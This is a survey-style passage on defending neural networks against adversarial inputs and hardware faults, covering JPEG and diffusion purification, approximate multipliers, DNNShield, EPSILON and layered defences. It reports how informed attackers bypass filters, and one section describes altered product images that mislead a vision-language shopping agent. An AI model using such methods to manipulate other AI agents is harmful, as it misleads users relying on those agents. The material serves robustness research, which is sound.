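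Khalid and colleagues then built an attack that accounts for the filter. It passes each trial image through the filter, checks how the network's top five probabilities have changed, and adjusts the added noise. The resulting images caused the intended mistakes despite the filters, with slightly lower confidence. They tested only one network and five mistakes, so the results show that such attacks are possible but not how often they succeed.

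*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested JPEG filtering on ImageNet with an attack budget of 4/255. A standard network behind the filter correctly classified 70.30% of clean images and 65.68% of images from an attacker who ignored the filter. An attacker who knows about the filter has to deal with JPEG's rounding, which masks the gradient because its slope is zero almost everywhere. One method is to run the real filter but calculate the gradient as if it had returned the image unchanged, which reduced accuracy to 18.70%. Accuracy fell to 5.19% when the attackers instead trained a small network to imitate JPEG and used its gradient. The first method works because the output of averaging and JPEG filters stays close to their input, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) points out.

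Input filtering can still help when the attacker knows about it. *DRIFT* (2026) tested an adversarial patch on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. With JPEG compression at quality 50, the patch reduced the task success rate by only 2% relative to normal. When the attacker included the compression in optimising the patch, the reduction was 28.7%, still much smaller than without JPEG.

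Räber and colleagues also tested neural networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. With one of them, Hyperprior, accuracy was 78.84% against an attack that used its gradients but only 0.98% against the imitation method. Replacing the gradients with random numbers made little difference to the first attack, which confirms that the gradients had carried no useful information.

Another model, CRDR, has a setting for how realistic the rebuilt image should look. At a high setting, it fills in plausible detail, such as new leaf texture on a tree. Under a 400-step attack, robust accuracy was 19.22% at the high setting and 7.68% at the low one. Räber and colleagues argue that realism itself makes the attack harder, since they found no more gradient masking at the high setting than at the low one. But the same filter had a robust accuracy of 36.10% after only ten attack steps, and its clean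 accuracy was only 62.02%. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta et al., 2026) lists an adversarially trained network with 62.42% clean accuracy and 33.20% under AutoAttack. Adding CRDR to eleven already robust networks made all of them less accurate.

### How diffusion purification works

Purification uses a generative model as the filter. The best-known method, DiffPure, comes from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It uses a diffusion model, which has learned to produce images by removing noise in small steps, and works as follows:

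1. Add random noise to the input. Each pixel value x becomes √a · x + √(1 − a) · z, where z is a random number of typical size 1 and a sets the amount of noise. The closer a is to 1, the less noise the filter adds.
2. Remove the noise gradually. At each step, the diffusion model estimates the noise in the image and subtracts part of it. Most versions also add a little fresh noise at each step.
3. Give the result to the ordinary classifier, which needs no retraining.

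Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and a is 0.9. The first step shrinks a pixel of 0.5 to 0.47 and adds noise of typical size 0.32. An attacker's change of 8/255 is 0.063 on this scale and shrinks to 0.060, about a fifth of the noise. The noise hides the change in any one pixel but less of the attack as a whole, because the attacker's coordinated changes add up over thousands of pixels while the random noise largely cancels.

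The main design choice is how much noise to add. Too little leaves the attack in place, while too much can destroy the object, causing the diffusion model to rebuild the image as something else. On CIFAR-10, *DiffAttack* (2023) found that clean accuracy fell steadily as noise increased, while robust accuracy peaked at a moderate level.

Purification generally doesn't restore the original image. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that it increased the average straight-line distance between adversarial CIFAR-10 images and their clean originals from 1.08 to 3.64. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also found that purifiers usually smooth or redirect an attacker's changes without reversing them.

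Liu and Wei attribute the protection to two other effects, shrinkage and randomness. They purified many slightly altered copies of an image with the same random numbers. The copies' average distance from their centre shrank from 1.00 to 0.24, so less of the attacker's change reached the classifier. When they used different random numbers each time, the distance grew to 3.28. The random numbers therefore affect the result far more than the attacker does, and an attacker who can't predict them doesn't know which purified image the classifier will receive.

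### Why purifiers are hard to test

An informed attacker needs the gradient of the whole process, including every denoising step. The usual calculation stores the intermediate results of all the steps at once, which can require more memory than a graphics processor has. The original evaluation of DiffPure therefore used approximate gradients. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, store only the image after each step and recalculate the rest as needed. This gives exact gradients with constant memory on the graphics processor, but takes about twice as long.

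With 100 attack steps, 20 random purifications per attack step and 100 denoising steps per purification, an attack on one image already takes 200,000 denoising steps, not counting the gradients, so researchers test few images. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) follows the common practice of using 512 images per dataset, while Du and colleagues used 510 from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet. Chance alone can move a result by about 4 percentage points with 500 images and by 8 to 10 with 100.

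Randomness makes the results vary even on the same images. When Du and colleagues ran three trials on 60 images and purified each finished adversarial image once, robust accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. Averaging the predictions over 50 purifications narrowed the range to 55.00–58.33%.

A test with a single purification also ignores an attacker who resubmits the same image until one purification fails. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) both criticise earlier evaluations for this omission. A majority vote over many purifications would stop this attacker, but each purification adds computation.

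### How the estimates fell

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, first showed that DiffPure's original result was much too high. They recommended calculating gradients directly and averaging them over several random purifications. *ADBM* (2024) used the full gradient with more averaging and more attack steps. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) went further and gave the attacker the random numbers the purifier would use, as did Liu and Wei. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

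| Evaluation | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, 2022 | AutoAttack with approximate gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD with direct gradients, averaged | 46.84% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | PGD with full gradients, averaged | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Adaptive-step PGD with exact gradients, averaged | 42.75% |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, 2024 | Attacker knows the random numbers | 16.8% |
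| Liu and Wei, 2025 | Attacker knows the random numbers | 23.7% |

On ImageNet at 4/255, Du and colleagues lowered the estimate for one network from 40.93% to 22% and for another from 44.39% to 34%.

Liu and Wei regard the extra robustness from unknown random numbers (see the last two rows of the table) as gradient masking, and count only the remaining 23.7% as genuine. But a real attacker normally can't know the numbers in advance, so about 43% is the better estimate for someone who submits an image once. That estimate could still fall if a method were found for making changes that work against most sets of random numbers. Attacks made for two different sets had a correlation of only 0.08, and averaging over many sets raised the correlation with the best attack only to 0.17. Even at 43%, DiffPure is far behind the best adversarially trained networks, which score about 75% at this budget.

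Newer purifiers do better. Nguyen and colleagues' purifier adds more noise than DiffPure and steers the denoising towards a point close enough to the input to preserve the object but not the attack. The steering has to stop early, because when it continued to the end, the purifier rebuilt the attacker's changes and robust accuracy was close to zero. The purifier takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on one H100 graphics processor, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure and 46.98 for an eight-pass version by Lee and Kim.

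On CIFAR-10, the new purifier scored 71.09% under AutoAttack, while an adversarially trained network of the same design scored 63.38%. Under PGD with averaging, the purifier scored 59.52% and the adversarially trained network 66.01%. AutoAttack is the weaker test for purifiers, as *AMRM-Pure* also notes, so the fairest comparison uses each defence's lower score, which puts adversarial training about four points ahead. Nguyen and colleagues call their 44.23% on ImageNet a record, but the 30 adversarially trained models in Bunzel's comparison average 46.69% at the same budget.

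Diffusion purification, like simple averaging, is weak against smooth changes. Kassis and colleagues designed a low-frequency attack whose changes resemble natural variation in an image, so the denoiser tends to keep them. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced two standard purifiers to 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, though the newer purifier it proposes did much better. These results shouldn't be ranked with the figures above, because the attack limits how different the image looks instead of using a fixed ε.

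### Purifying what a web agent sees

Most of these tests use small images of single objects. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) tested purifiers on an AI agent that shops online. The agent uses Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes in both images and text. It sees a web page with five products and has to choose the one a user asked for. The attacker alters the photo of a wrong product to make the agent pick it instead. The attack budget is 64/255, large enough for people to notice the change but still recognise the product.

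To compare filters fairly, Lin and colleagues matched them by how much they reduced accuracy on unaltered pages. Their main purifier adds noise at two levels, with more in the areas the model attends to, and removes it in four steps. It reduced that accuracy by 3.0 percentage points, so they compared it with JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction and added random noise, each at the strongest setting that reduced accuracy by no more than that.

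The attacker did not know about the filter but had optimised the changes to survive compression, resizing, noise and blur, as images on the web often have to. Without any filter, the attack succeeded on 37 of 60 pages, so the agent chose correctly on at most 38%. Lightweight filters hardly helped, with accuracy of at most 40.0%, while the purifier raised it to 85.0%. On a separate set of 273 pages with a wider set of attacks, accuracy was 83.2% with the purifier and 44.0% with the lightweight filters. Stronger JPEG compression, at quality 10, raised accuracy to 68.3% on the original attacked pages but lowered it by 7.5 points on clean pages.

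Image size matters as much as the choice of filter. Diffusion models often work at a fixed size, such as 256 × 256 pixels, and existing purifiers shrink the input to fit. In a photograph 1,024 pixels wide, this reduces a letter 8 pixels across to 2. When the agent answered questions about text in photographs, shrinking the images lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points. Purifying overlapping tiles at the original size lowered it by only 4.0 points, but this figure depends on a majority vote over 20 purifications, which take about 28 seconds per photograph at 1.41 seconds each. Averaging the scores of four purifications is faster but lowers clean accuracy by 10.8 points.

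Adjusting the noise to each image did not help. Removing the purifier's attention-based noise levels made no clear difference. Another purifier, which estimates from each image how much noise to use, reached 56.7% robust accuracy, while a fixed amount reached 75.0% with the same loss of accuracy on clean images. The estimate hardly changed when the attacker altered the image smoothly, because smooth changes look like ordinary image content.

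Lin and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of each filter. The attack ran for 60 steps through the filter, using the gradient of every denoising step. The purifier's figure in the table differs slightly from the 85.0% above because the table's unaware attacker uses the wider set of attacks.

| Filter | Clean cost | Robust accuracy, attacker unaware | Robust accuracy, attacker informed |
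|---|---|---|---|
| Purifier with two noise levels | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Same purifier with more noise outside the attended areas | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Purifier with one fixed noise level | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG at quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added random noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |

The purifiers kept much more of their accuracy than the low-compute filters, but their true robustness may be lower. On 20 of the pages, extending the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart lowered the fixed-noise purifier's accuracy by another 15 points and the main purifier's by another 2.5. The version that scored 80.8% was not given this longer test. It loses only 2.3 points more on clean pages than the main purifier, so it is the obvious one to test against a stronger attack.

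## Approximate arithmetic as a defence

Approximate arithmetic runs the network on circuits that sometimes give slightly wrong results when they multiply and add. It doesn't change the weights or, unlike an input filter, the image. Engineers developed these circuits to save energy, and some later proposed that the errors could also disrupt adversarial inputs. Most of the defences described so far need extra computation, while this one could save energy.

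### Why inexact circuits save energy

A chip uses energy each time a transistor switches, so a circuit with fewer transistors uses less energy. It often finishes sooner too, because the signal passes through fewer stages. Neural networks suit approximate circuits of this kind because they perform billions of multiplications and usually tolerate small errors in them. *Hardware Approximate Techniques for Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (Armeniakos, Zervakis and colleagues, 2022) surveys the designs. One design saved 81% of the energy on a large ImageNet classifier with 16-bit numbers and lost 0.47% accuracy.

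Approximate arithmetic saves less energy when the exact version already uses little. Most current chips for running networks use 8-bit numbers, which need only small multipliers. With 8-bit numbers on CIFAR-100, one approximate design saved 35% of the energy with almost no loss of accuracy, and another saved 19% with a 2% loss. Memory also uses between 30% and 80% of a system's energy, and approximate arithmetic doesn't reduce that. If multipliers use 30% of a device's energy, halving their consumption saves 15% overall.

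### An adder that is wrong half the time

*Defensive Approximation* (Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues, 2020) first proposed using these errors to defend against adversarial inputs. Its multiplier uses a very simple adder. An exact full adder takes two bits, A and B, and a carry from the column to the right. It counts the ones among these three bits and returns the count as two bits, a sum and a carry-out. The carry-out is worth 2, so a count of 3 gives a sum of 1 and a carry-out of 1.

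The approximate adder sets the sum equal to B and the carry-out equal to A. It needs only two buffers to pass the bits along, and no logic. Its output equals 2A + B, while the correct value is A + B + carry-in, so the error is A minus the carry-in.

| A | B | Carry-in | Correct value | Approximate value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
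| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The adder is wrong for four of the eight input combinations. An error changes the result by 2 in the column worth 2 and by 4 in the column worth 4.

A multiplier uses many of these adders. In binary, 3 × 3 is 11 × 11, and long multiplication adds the rows 011 and 110 to get 1001, or 9. If the second row feeds input A and the first feeds input B, both bits in the column worth 2 are 1 and there is no carry-in, so the adder's error is +1 and the result rises by 2. In the column worth 4, A and the carry-in are both 1, so there is no error. The circuit returns 1011, which is 11 in decimal. With the rows swapped, it returns 7. The direction of the error therefore depends on the wiring as well as the adder.

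Guesmi and colleagues used the adder in only one part of a 32-bit floating-point multiplier. To multiply two such numbers, a chip adds their exponents and multiplies their mantissas, the digits that the exponent scales. Only the mantissa multiplication, which uses 81% of the multiplier's power, is approximate, because errors in the exponent would be far too large, as the bit-flip examples showed. In the small example, 1.5 × 1.5, both mantissas are 1.1 in binary, and the circuit returns 2.75 instead of 2.25.

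In 100 million random multiplications, the full-size circuit returned a result larger in magnitude than the correct product 96% of the time. The error averaged 33% of the correct product, and larger products generally had larger errors. Even so, using this circuit for the multiplications in the convolution layers of LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, lowered its clean accuracy only from 97.93% to 97.67% without retraining.

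A convolution layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds the products. The sum is large where the image resembles the filter. Because the multiplier inflates large products most, the approximate layer responded more strongly than the exact one to close matches and less strongly to poor ones.

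### Attacks made on the exact network

The first test assumed an attacker who has the network's weights but doesn't know that the chip is inexact. Guesmi and colleagues made adversarial images that fooled the exact network and ran them on the approximate one. They used LeNet-5 on MNIST and AlexNet, a larger network, on CIFAR-10. They also tested HEAP, a more accurate approximate multiplier with an average error of 12%. The table shows the share of attacks that still succeeded.

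| Attack | LeNet-5, main circuit | LeNet-5, HEAP | AlexNet, main circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 12% | 16% | 38% |
| PGD | 28% | 30% | 31% |
| JSMA (changes few pixels) | 9% | 42% | 32% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1% | 6% | 17% |
| DeepFool | 17% | 18% | 35% |
| Local search | 18% | 41% | 36% |
| Boundary Attack | 17% | 22% | 37% |
| HopSkipJump | 2% | 4% | 12% |

These figures favour the approximate network because every test image was chosen for fooling the exact one. Any network that calculates slightly differently would escape some of the attacks. The Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump attacks were the least successful. Both search for the smallest change that works, so their images lie just beyond the boundary between two labels. In the two-weight classifier, a change of 0.34 per coordinate lowers the score from 1 to −0.02, and an arithmetic error of +0.03 restores the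 correct answer. A change of 0.8 lowers the score to −1.4, and the same error leaves the answer wrong.

In a second test on MNIST, the attacker had no access to the weights and trained a substitute network on the target's answers. Between 0% and 27% of these attacks fooled the approximate network, while 100% of the corresponding attacks fooled the exact one. Images with minimal changes rarely transfer between two networks with a 100% success rate, so the comparison may include only images that had already fooled the exact network.

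### Larger margins or obstructed attacks

Guesmi and colleagues attribute the protection to the approximate network's higher confidence. For 1,000 digits, they measured the gap between the probabilities of the correct label and the runner-up. The gap exceeded 0.8 for 74.5% of the digits on the approximate network, compared with fewer than 20% on the exact one. They argue that exaggerating the strongest features widens this gap, so an attacker has to change the image more. They also consider it important that the error depends on the input, because this makes the approximate network's decision boundary differ irregularly from the exact network's.

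But a classifier can become more confident without becoming harder to attack. If a circuit inflated every product in the two-weight classifier by a third, the input (1, 1) would score 1.33 instead of 1, and the probability of "yes" would rise from 0.73 to 0.79. The change needed to flip the answer would still be 1/3, because the inflation scales every score by the same factor without changing its sign.

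The results for HEAP also count against the confidence explanation. HEAP blocked six of the eight attacks nearly as well as the main circuit, even though it overestimates only 34% of products and weakened the important features that the main circuit strengthened. A simpler explanation for both circuits is that each moves the decision boundary enough to stop adversarial images made for a different boundary from working. If so, an attacker could get past the defence by making images for the approximate network itself.

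Testing that attacker was slow because Guesmi and colleagues had to simulate the circuit in software. Generating one adversarial image took five to six days on a laptop processor, so they tried only two attacks, on a small number of digits. Both eventually succeeded but needed larger changes than on the exact network. The average L2 distance rose by 5.12 with DeepFool and by 1.23 with Carlini–Wagner. The smaller increase is the better guide, because a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the change needed, and a stronger attack might reduce that increase further.

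### Signs of gradient masking

Two years later, a faster simulation allowed Guesmi, Alouani and colleagues (2022) to run more tests. In *Defending with Errors*, they built the same kind of multiplier for bfloat16 numbers and gave the attacker full knowledge of it. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.06 (about 15/255), accuracy was 80% under the fast gradient sign method and 90% under PGD, counting only images that the exact network had classified correctly. Even allowing for this selection, the best adversarially trained networks score about 75% at roughly half that budget, so a claim of 90% without adversarial training needs unusually strong evidence.

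The MNIST result can't be a true measure of robustness. Accuracy was 80% under the fast gradient sign method and 85% under PGD at a budget of 0.5. That budget lets an attacker turn every digit into the same mid-grey square. The circuit always makes the same errors on the same input, so it would give all those squares the same label. Its true robust accuracy at that budget can't be much more than 10%.

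PGD should also do more damage than the one-step method, but here it did less. Both are signs of gradient masking. Guesmi and colleagues themselves found that stacking approximate layers made many of the input gradients almost zero, so PGD had no direction to follow. They accept that an attacker could train a smooth substitute for the circuit and use its gradients, because the circuit's errors repeat. Räber and colleagues trained such a substitute for JPEG compression, and accuracy fell to 5.19% when they attacked using its gradients.

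Among the larger networks, AlexNet lost 14% accuracy and VGG-11, an ImageNet classifier, lost 26% when every convolution and fully connected layer used approximate arithmetic. Keeping the first layer exact recovered most of the loss, so the attack tests on these networks did the same. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was then 73%, compared with 76.3% for the exact network.

In simulation, the approximate 32-bit multiplier used 51% less energy than an exact one. An exact bfloat16 multiplier used 60% less, with no loss of accuracy, and an approximate bfloat16 multiplier used 81% less. An owner concerned only with energy should therefore reduce the number of bits before using approximation.

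### Fewer bits as a defence

Defensive quantization tries to gain robustness from reduced numerical precision. Quantization rounds weights, and sometimes the values passed between layers, to a small set of levels, such as the 16 levels of a 4-bit number. As with bit-depth reduction of pixels, the rounding removes some of an attacker's changes and enlarges others.

Guesmi and colleagues trained 4-bit networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with adversarial images made for a 32-bit network. When both weights and intermediate values had 4 bits, 60% of images from the fast gradient sign method succeeded, as did 74% from PGD and 68% from Carlini–Wagner. With the approximate multiplier, the rates were 38%, 31% and 17%. With bfloat16 numbers and exact multiplication, every attack succeeded because the rounding errors were orders of magnitude smaller than the approximate circuit's errors, so arithmetic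 errors must be fairly large to disrupt even these attacks.

Quantization can mask gradients too. In work by Galloway and colleagues, binarized networks, which reduce numbers to one bit, sometimes did better under attack than full-precision ones. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey that cites this work, attributes the advantage to gradient masking and calls the robustness only apparent.

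### Results with other multipliers

Siddique and Hoque (2021), in *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?*, tested eight approximate 8-bit multipliers in LeNet-5. They generated every attack using the exact network, so the attacker was again unaware of the approximate multipliers. One attack, which reduces an image's contrast, lowered accuracy by 0.06% in the exact network and by 53% in an approximate one.

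The network with the worst multiplier scored 45% under the attack. The 53-point loss appears to be measured from the exact network's 98%, but this approximate network scored only 93% without an attack, so the attack lowered its accuracy by 48 points. The networks with the other seven multipliers all stayed at 87% or above. Faint ink could also lower contrast, so the result shows a weakness on pale digits more than a clever attack.

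The same multiplier also did badly against PGD. At a budget of 0.05, the network using it lost 23 points of accuracy, while the exact network lost 1 point. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the approximate and exact networks had similar accuracy under the gradient attacks, so approximation gave no clear protection there.

Siddique and Hoque say their results contradict those of Guesmi and colleagues, but the two studies used different arithmetic and different attacks. Guesmi and colleagues used 32-bit floating-point numbers and a multiplier with an average error of 33%. Siddique and Hoque's 8-bit circuits were much more accurate. They report average errors of 1.12% and 1.54% for two of them, though on a different scale. They also fixed the size of each attack in advance, so many images ended up too far past the decision boundary for small arithmetic errors to bring them back. Guesmi and colleagues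 included several attacks that stop just past the boundary.

Together, the studies suggest that a large arithmetic error can spoil an attack that barely succeeded, but that a small one often can't. Siddique and Hoque also found that less accurate multipliers generally made their networks lose more accuracy under attack, whereas a defence based on arithmetic errors needs the errors to reduce that loss.

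*Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers* (Askarizadeh, Farahmand and colleagues, 2024) tests six newer 8-bit multipliers on deeper networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, with CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose by up to about 10 points in some tests and fell by up to 30 in others. The largest fall came from a multiplier that uses only three of the eight bits and also lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 93.54% to 86.16%. The samples were small, judging by the LeNet-5 tests, where every reported difference is a multiple of 1.5625 points, or one image in 64. If the samples for the deeper networks were of similar size, a 10-point gain is about six images and could easily be chance.

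### Random noise in analog chips

The approximate multipliers described so far make the same error whenever they receive the same numbers, whereas analog chips add errors that vary at random. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, used an IBM chip that stores each weight as the electrical conductance of memory devices. The chip applies voltages to the devices, and the resulting currents add up to the weighted sum. Writing a conductance is imprecise, and reading it adds more noise.

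On CIFAR-10, the chip had 84.31% clean accuracy, about four points below the original network. It resisted PGD, the Square Attack and a one-pixel attack better than the digital versions. This is better evidence than the earlier PGD results because the last two attacks don't use gradients, so gradient masking can't stop them. However, the attacker made the images on a simulation of the chip. When Lammie and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the chip itself, PGD and the one-pixel attack succeeded more often, though still less often than on digital hardware. The noise also gave some protection in a simulation of a language model with about 125 million weights.

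Lammie and colleagues then simulated different kinds of noise, each strong enough to reduce clean accuracy by the same amount. Input-independent noise added to a layer's output protected the network better than noise in the weights, whose effect depends on the input. This result is hard to reconcile with Guesmi and colleagues' view that approximate arithmetic is protective because its errors depend on the input. The protection may also weaken over time, since chip designers are working to reduce the noise.

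Uncontrolled variation in arithmetic can also help an attacker. Graphics processors add numbers in a varying order, which can change how the results are rounded, and *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) identifies this as a source of vulnerability. The paper describes an attack that needs no access to the network's internals and searches for properties of an outside workload that exploit the variation.

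### DNNShield and high-confidence attacks

An attacker can overcome a fixed amount of arithmetic error by pushing the image further past the decision boundary. Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues tested this in *DNNShield* (2022), using VGG16 and ResNet50 on ImageNet. They rebuilt defensive approximation with seven 8-bit multipliers and attacked it with images that the exact network misclassified with increasing confidence. When that confidence was high, the approximate networks recovered the correct label less than 20% of the time.

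The approximate network also served as a detector, which raised an alarm when its label differed from the exact network's. The detector worked better on weak attacks but caught fewer than half of the high-confidence ones. In a test that injected errors directly into VGG16's activations, the highest fixed error rate caught most attacks but also flagged 80% of normal images.

DNNShield, their own detector, therefore matches the amount of error to the network's confidence. It works in four steps:

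1. Run the full network and record its output probabilities.
2. Choose a limit on the share of weights to drop. The more confident the prediction, the higher the limit.
3. For each filter, pick a random share up to that limit, drop that share of its weights, starting with the smallest, and run the network again.
4. Add up the differences between the two sets of probabilities. A small total means a normal image and a large one means an attack. In between, repeat the third step and average the totals, up to a maximum of four or eight runs.

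If the probabilities change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the absolute differences add up to 0.6. A normal image classified with high confidence usually keeps its label when many small weights are missing, while an adversarial image's label is more likely to change. Dropping weights regardless of size didn't work, because losing a few large ones changed the network's output on normal images so much that over 90% of those images set off false alarms.

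| Detector | Detection rate, VGG16 | False alarms, VGG16 | Detection rate, ResNet50 | False alarms, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNNShield | 86% | 6% | 88% | 6% |
| Feature squeezing | 55% | 6% | 79% | 3% |
| Approximate multiplier | 36% | 29% | 15% | 19% |

The gap was widest on the strongest attacks. For one high-confidence attack on VGG16, DNNShield caught 93% of images, and the other two detectors caught 4% each.

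Samavatian and colleagues also designed attacks against DNNShield in which the adversarial image had to produce the same probabilities as a normal image of the wrong class. This was difficult at the most demanding setting, where the attack produced a misclassified image in 58% of attempts on VGG16 and 31% on ResNet50. DNNShield caught 81% of those images on VGG16 and 39% on ResNet50, so about 11% and 19% of all attempts, respectively, fooled the network and escaped detection. The changes to the images were large enough to see.

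A second attack included the varying noise in its search and never found a working image. Samavatian and colleagues count this as a sign of robustness, but Carlini and Wagner's first attack on a randomised detector also did poorly until they rewrote the attack's objective. The random choice of weights makes it harder to plan for one particular error, but an attacker can still look for images that work for most choices.

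DNNShield loses the energy saving that made approximate arithmetic attractive. It needs at least one full run and one partial run per image. On a custom accelerator, this took 1.53 times as long as the unprotected network for ResNet50 and twice as long for VGG16. On an ordinary graphics processor, it took 15 to 25 times as long.

### EPSILON and faults on approximate hardware

Approximate chips develop faults as exact ones do, and the faults can do more damage. *EPSILON* (Khalil and Hoque, 2025) cites research in which an approximate network lost up to 66% of its accuracy to a permanently faulty bit, while an exact network with the same fault lost 9%. A monitor for an approximate chip also has to distinguish faults from intended approximation errors, which would trigger false alarms in an exact checksum.

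EPSILON does this by examining the weights, which approximate multiplication leaves unchanged. Before deployment, it records the average, standard deviation and quartiles of each layer's weights, and the pattern of zeros among them. It requires a network with several exits, which are small classifiers placed at different depths. If any exit is confident enough, the device returns that exit's answer and skips the check. Otherwise, EPSILON compares each layer's current pattern of zeros with the recorded one. In a layer that differs too much, it replaces any weight far from the average with the nearest recorded quartile.

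The limit is at least three standard deviations and is wider for more important layers. Suppose a layer has an average of 0, a standard deviation of 0.1, quartiles near −0.07 and 0.07, and a limit of 0.35. If a fault turns 0.2 into 0.9, EPSILON replaces the value with 0.07, which is wrong but close to the original. It does not repair a fault that turns 0.2 into −0.2, because −0.2 is within the limit.

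Khalil and Hoque simulated memory bits stuck at 1 in 10%, 30% or 50% of a layer's weights. They report accuracy after repair but no detection or false-alarm rates. The headline figure of 80.05% is for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with one multiplier, averaged over four fault locations and the three fault rates. It is also the highest of the nine averages in their main comparison, which go down to 60.06%. Averaging the published results in the same way gives 72.9% for a multi-exit network without EPSILON and 62.6% for an ordinary network. (The averages printed in the paper, 76.19% and 61.23%, don't match its individual results.)

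EPSILON does much worse when the faults are in the first layer, because errors there spread through the whole network. With EPSILON, VGG16 scored 39.24% when 30% of that layer's weights were faulty and 25.78% when 50% were. For WideResNet with the same multiplier and 50% of the weights faulty, EPSILON scored 11.12%, lower than the 32.72% scored by the ordinary network without repair.

The confidence check is another weak point. Khalil and Hoque recommend a threshold of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, so a damaged network that gives a wrong answer with 60% confidence never triggers an inspection. The inspection covers only the weights, so a broken multiplier with intact weights would leave the recorded statistics unchanged. Repair also assumes spare storage for the new value, since the device can't rewrite a stuck bit.

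EPSILON took 95 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 192 for the ordinary network. Khalil and Hoque attribute the difference to the early exits, which let the device stop before the last layer. On ImageNet, EPSILON took 220 milliseconds per image, compared with 246.

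## Combining the defences in one deployed system

Protecting a deployed network against both faults and attacks requires several defences, because most defences address only one cause of wrong answers. Shafique and colleagues list gradient masking, pre-processing filters and adversarial retraining as the countermeasures to adversarial inputs. None of these would reveal a flipped memory bit, and gradient masking does little even against adversarial inputs.

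The table shows how the main defences perform against four threats, where "natural noise" means fog, dirt on the lens and similar disturbances. "Prevents" means the answer tends to stay correct, "detects" means an alarm tends to go off, and "misses" means neither happens.

| Defence | Adversarial input | Altered weights | Computation error | Natural noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Prevents, for changes like those in training | Misses | Misses | Prevents if slight |
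| Training with bit errors | Misses | Prevents | Prevents if training included such errors | Misses |
| Hash or checksum of the weights | Misses | Detects | Misses | Misses |
| Error-correcting code | Misses | Prevents, in the weights it covers | Misses | Misses |
| Checksums on matrix multiplication | Misses | Detects if the reference sums are older than the change | Detects in multiplications | Misses |
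| Limits on activation values | Misses | May prevent large errors | Prevents large errors | Misses |
| Second run on another processor | Misses | Detects if it has its own copy of the weights | Detects | Misses |
| Detector of adversarial inputs | Detects | May detect | May detect | May raise false alarms |
| Monitor for unfamiliar inputs | Misses most small changes | May detect | May detect | Detects |
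| Input filter | Prevents | Misses | Misses | Prevents if it suits the noise |
| Approximate arithmetic | Prevents attacks made for the exact network | Misses | Misses | Misses |

Defences that work well against faults do nothing about adversarial inputs. The reverse is mostly true, although adversarial-input detectors that measure activations or power use may also catch some faults, since a fault can disturb those measurements.

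### One camera frame from filter to brakes

Suppose someone has slightly altered a stop sign so that a car's network reads it as a 60 km/h limit. A car with a full set of defences could process the image as follows. The design is hypothetical, but researchers have tested each part separately.

1. The camera delivers the frame. The device keeps the original and makes a filtered copy, which may remove part of the alteration.
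2. The weights arrive from memory and the device checks their hash. It matches, because nobody has touched them.
3. An adversarially trained network processes the filtered copy. Checksums test each matrix multiplication and a range limiter cuts off extreme values. Neither finds anything wrong.
4. If the remaining alteration is weak enough, the network answers "stop sign" and the attack has failed. Otherwise it answers "60 km/h".
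5. A detector examines the network's activations. If it raises an alarm, the device discards the label.
6. The driving software combines the label, or the lack of one, with the map and other sensors, and decides whether to brake.

If the attack survives step 4 and the detector misses it, only the map or another independent source can reveal the missing stop sign.

The time available for each input limits which defences a system can combine. In the driving example from the paper on Ranger, the car has 33 milliseconds per frame and the network takes 25.5. Published overheads are 0.35% for HASHTAG's weight check, 11.98% for matrix checksums, 0.53% for Ranger and about 8.5% for the NIC detector. Adding all four brings the total to about 31 milliseconds, which leaves about 2 milliseconds for an input filter. This estimate is rough because the percentages come from different chips and networks.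 JPEG compression might fit in the remaining time, but a diffusion purifier would take far too long.

### Whether protection multiplies

Layering defences is appealing because their miss rates multiply if they fail independently. If three such layers each miss 20% of attacks, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%, of attacks pass all three. If all three layers miss the same attacks, 20% still get through and two of the layers add no protection.

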